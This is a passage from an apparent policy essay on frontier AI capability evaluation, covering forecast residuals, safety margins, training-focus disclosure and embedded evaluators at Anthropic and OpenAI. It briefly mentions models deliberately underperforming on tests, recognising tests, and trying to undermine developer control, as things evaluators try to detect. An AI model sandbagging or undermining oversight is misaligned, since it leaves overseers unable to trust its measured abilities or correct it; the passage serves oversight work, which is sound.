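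These figures assume that the errors in the two tests are independent, which is more likely if the second round uses reserve tests from a different maker.

Large negative residuals also deserve a retest, because the model may have refused tasks or held back on purpose. Small positive residuals can also matter when they recur. Four models in a row from one developer, each 4 points above its prediction, have an average residual twice its standard error, although none is remarkable alone.

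A residual chart can't show how close a model is to being dangerous. A strong model may cross a danger threshold even when its residual is zero, and a large spike in a weak model may be harmless. Evaluators therefore also need an action line on the absolute score, set below the threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

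The forecasting errors described earlier suggest how large the margin should be. With a 90% interval about 16 points wide, a model forecast to be 8 points below the threshold has roughly a 5% chance of being above it. Setting the action line 8 points below the threshold would bring safeguards forward by about seven months at the recent pace of progress. That is a substantial burden for a developer and a good reason to narrow the interval by testing the model, since a direct measurement needs a smaller margin than a forecast.

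### Disclosure of training focus

Evaluators who know which models had specialised training can concentrate their expensive tests on those models. Developers rarely publish enough detail for this. For example, Anthropic describes the training data of Opus 4.8 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, a description that could fit almost any leading model.

A useful disclosure could be short. The developer would give the approximate share of post-training compute spent on each broad field, state whether any tasks involved security or biology, and list any skills it tried to suppress, since these may return after fine-tuning.

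Developers may object that such a list would help their competitors. Broad shares by field would reveal much less than the training tasks themselves. Any developers who refuse to publish even the shares could give the details confidentially to evaluators working inside the company.

Disclosing training aims is not enough by itself, because a skill can emerge without direct training. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software emerged this way, so an honest list of the model's training aims might have left it out.

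### What embedded evaluators can see

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Outsiders already had some early access to models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provided their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. The new arrangements give evaluators more information about how models acquire their skills and tendencies.

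Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with its own terms. The table draws on these announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

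| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public information | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions | It can't publish what employees tell it without confirmation |
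| Transluce at OpenAI | Raw reasoning, internal tests, past transcripts and at least one internal-only model | It can't publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This access could help evaluators explain a residual as well as measure it. Training data could show whether a model practised hacking, and a series of checkpoints could show when its skill began to exceed the forecast. Evaluators who can read a model's raw reasoning are more likely to notice that it recognised a test or deliberately underperformed. With access to internal-only models, they could also find a spike well before public release.

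However, OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they mostly concern what models tend to do rather than how well they could hack or help make a weapon. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. To cover dangerous skills as well, OpenAI could let an organisation with similar expertise in biology or cybersecurity run the standing hazard tests on its checkpoints.

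Critics also doubt that OpenAI's evaluators will have enough access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

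Evaluators with broader access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

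Short pilots will also miss spikes that appear between visits. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. At 14 points a year, general capability rises by 3.5 points in a quarter, which is less than Mythos Preview's spike. Each report could include the latest chart of residuals. Competitors would learn little about how the developer trained the model from a number such as "6 points above prediction in hacking", so evaluators could probably publish the number even when the developer redacts the explanation.
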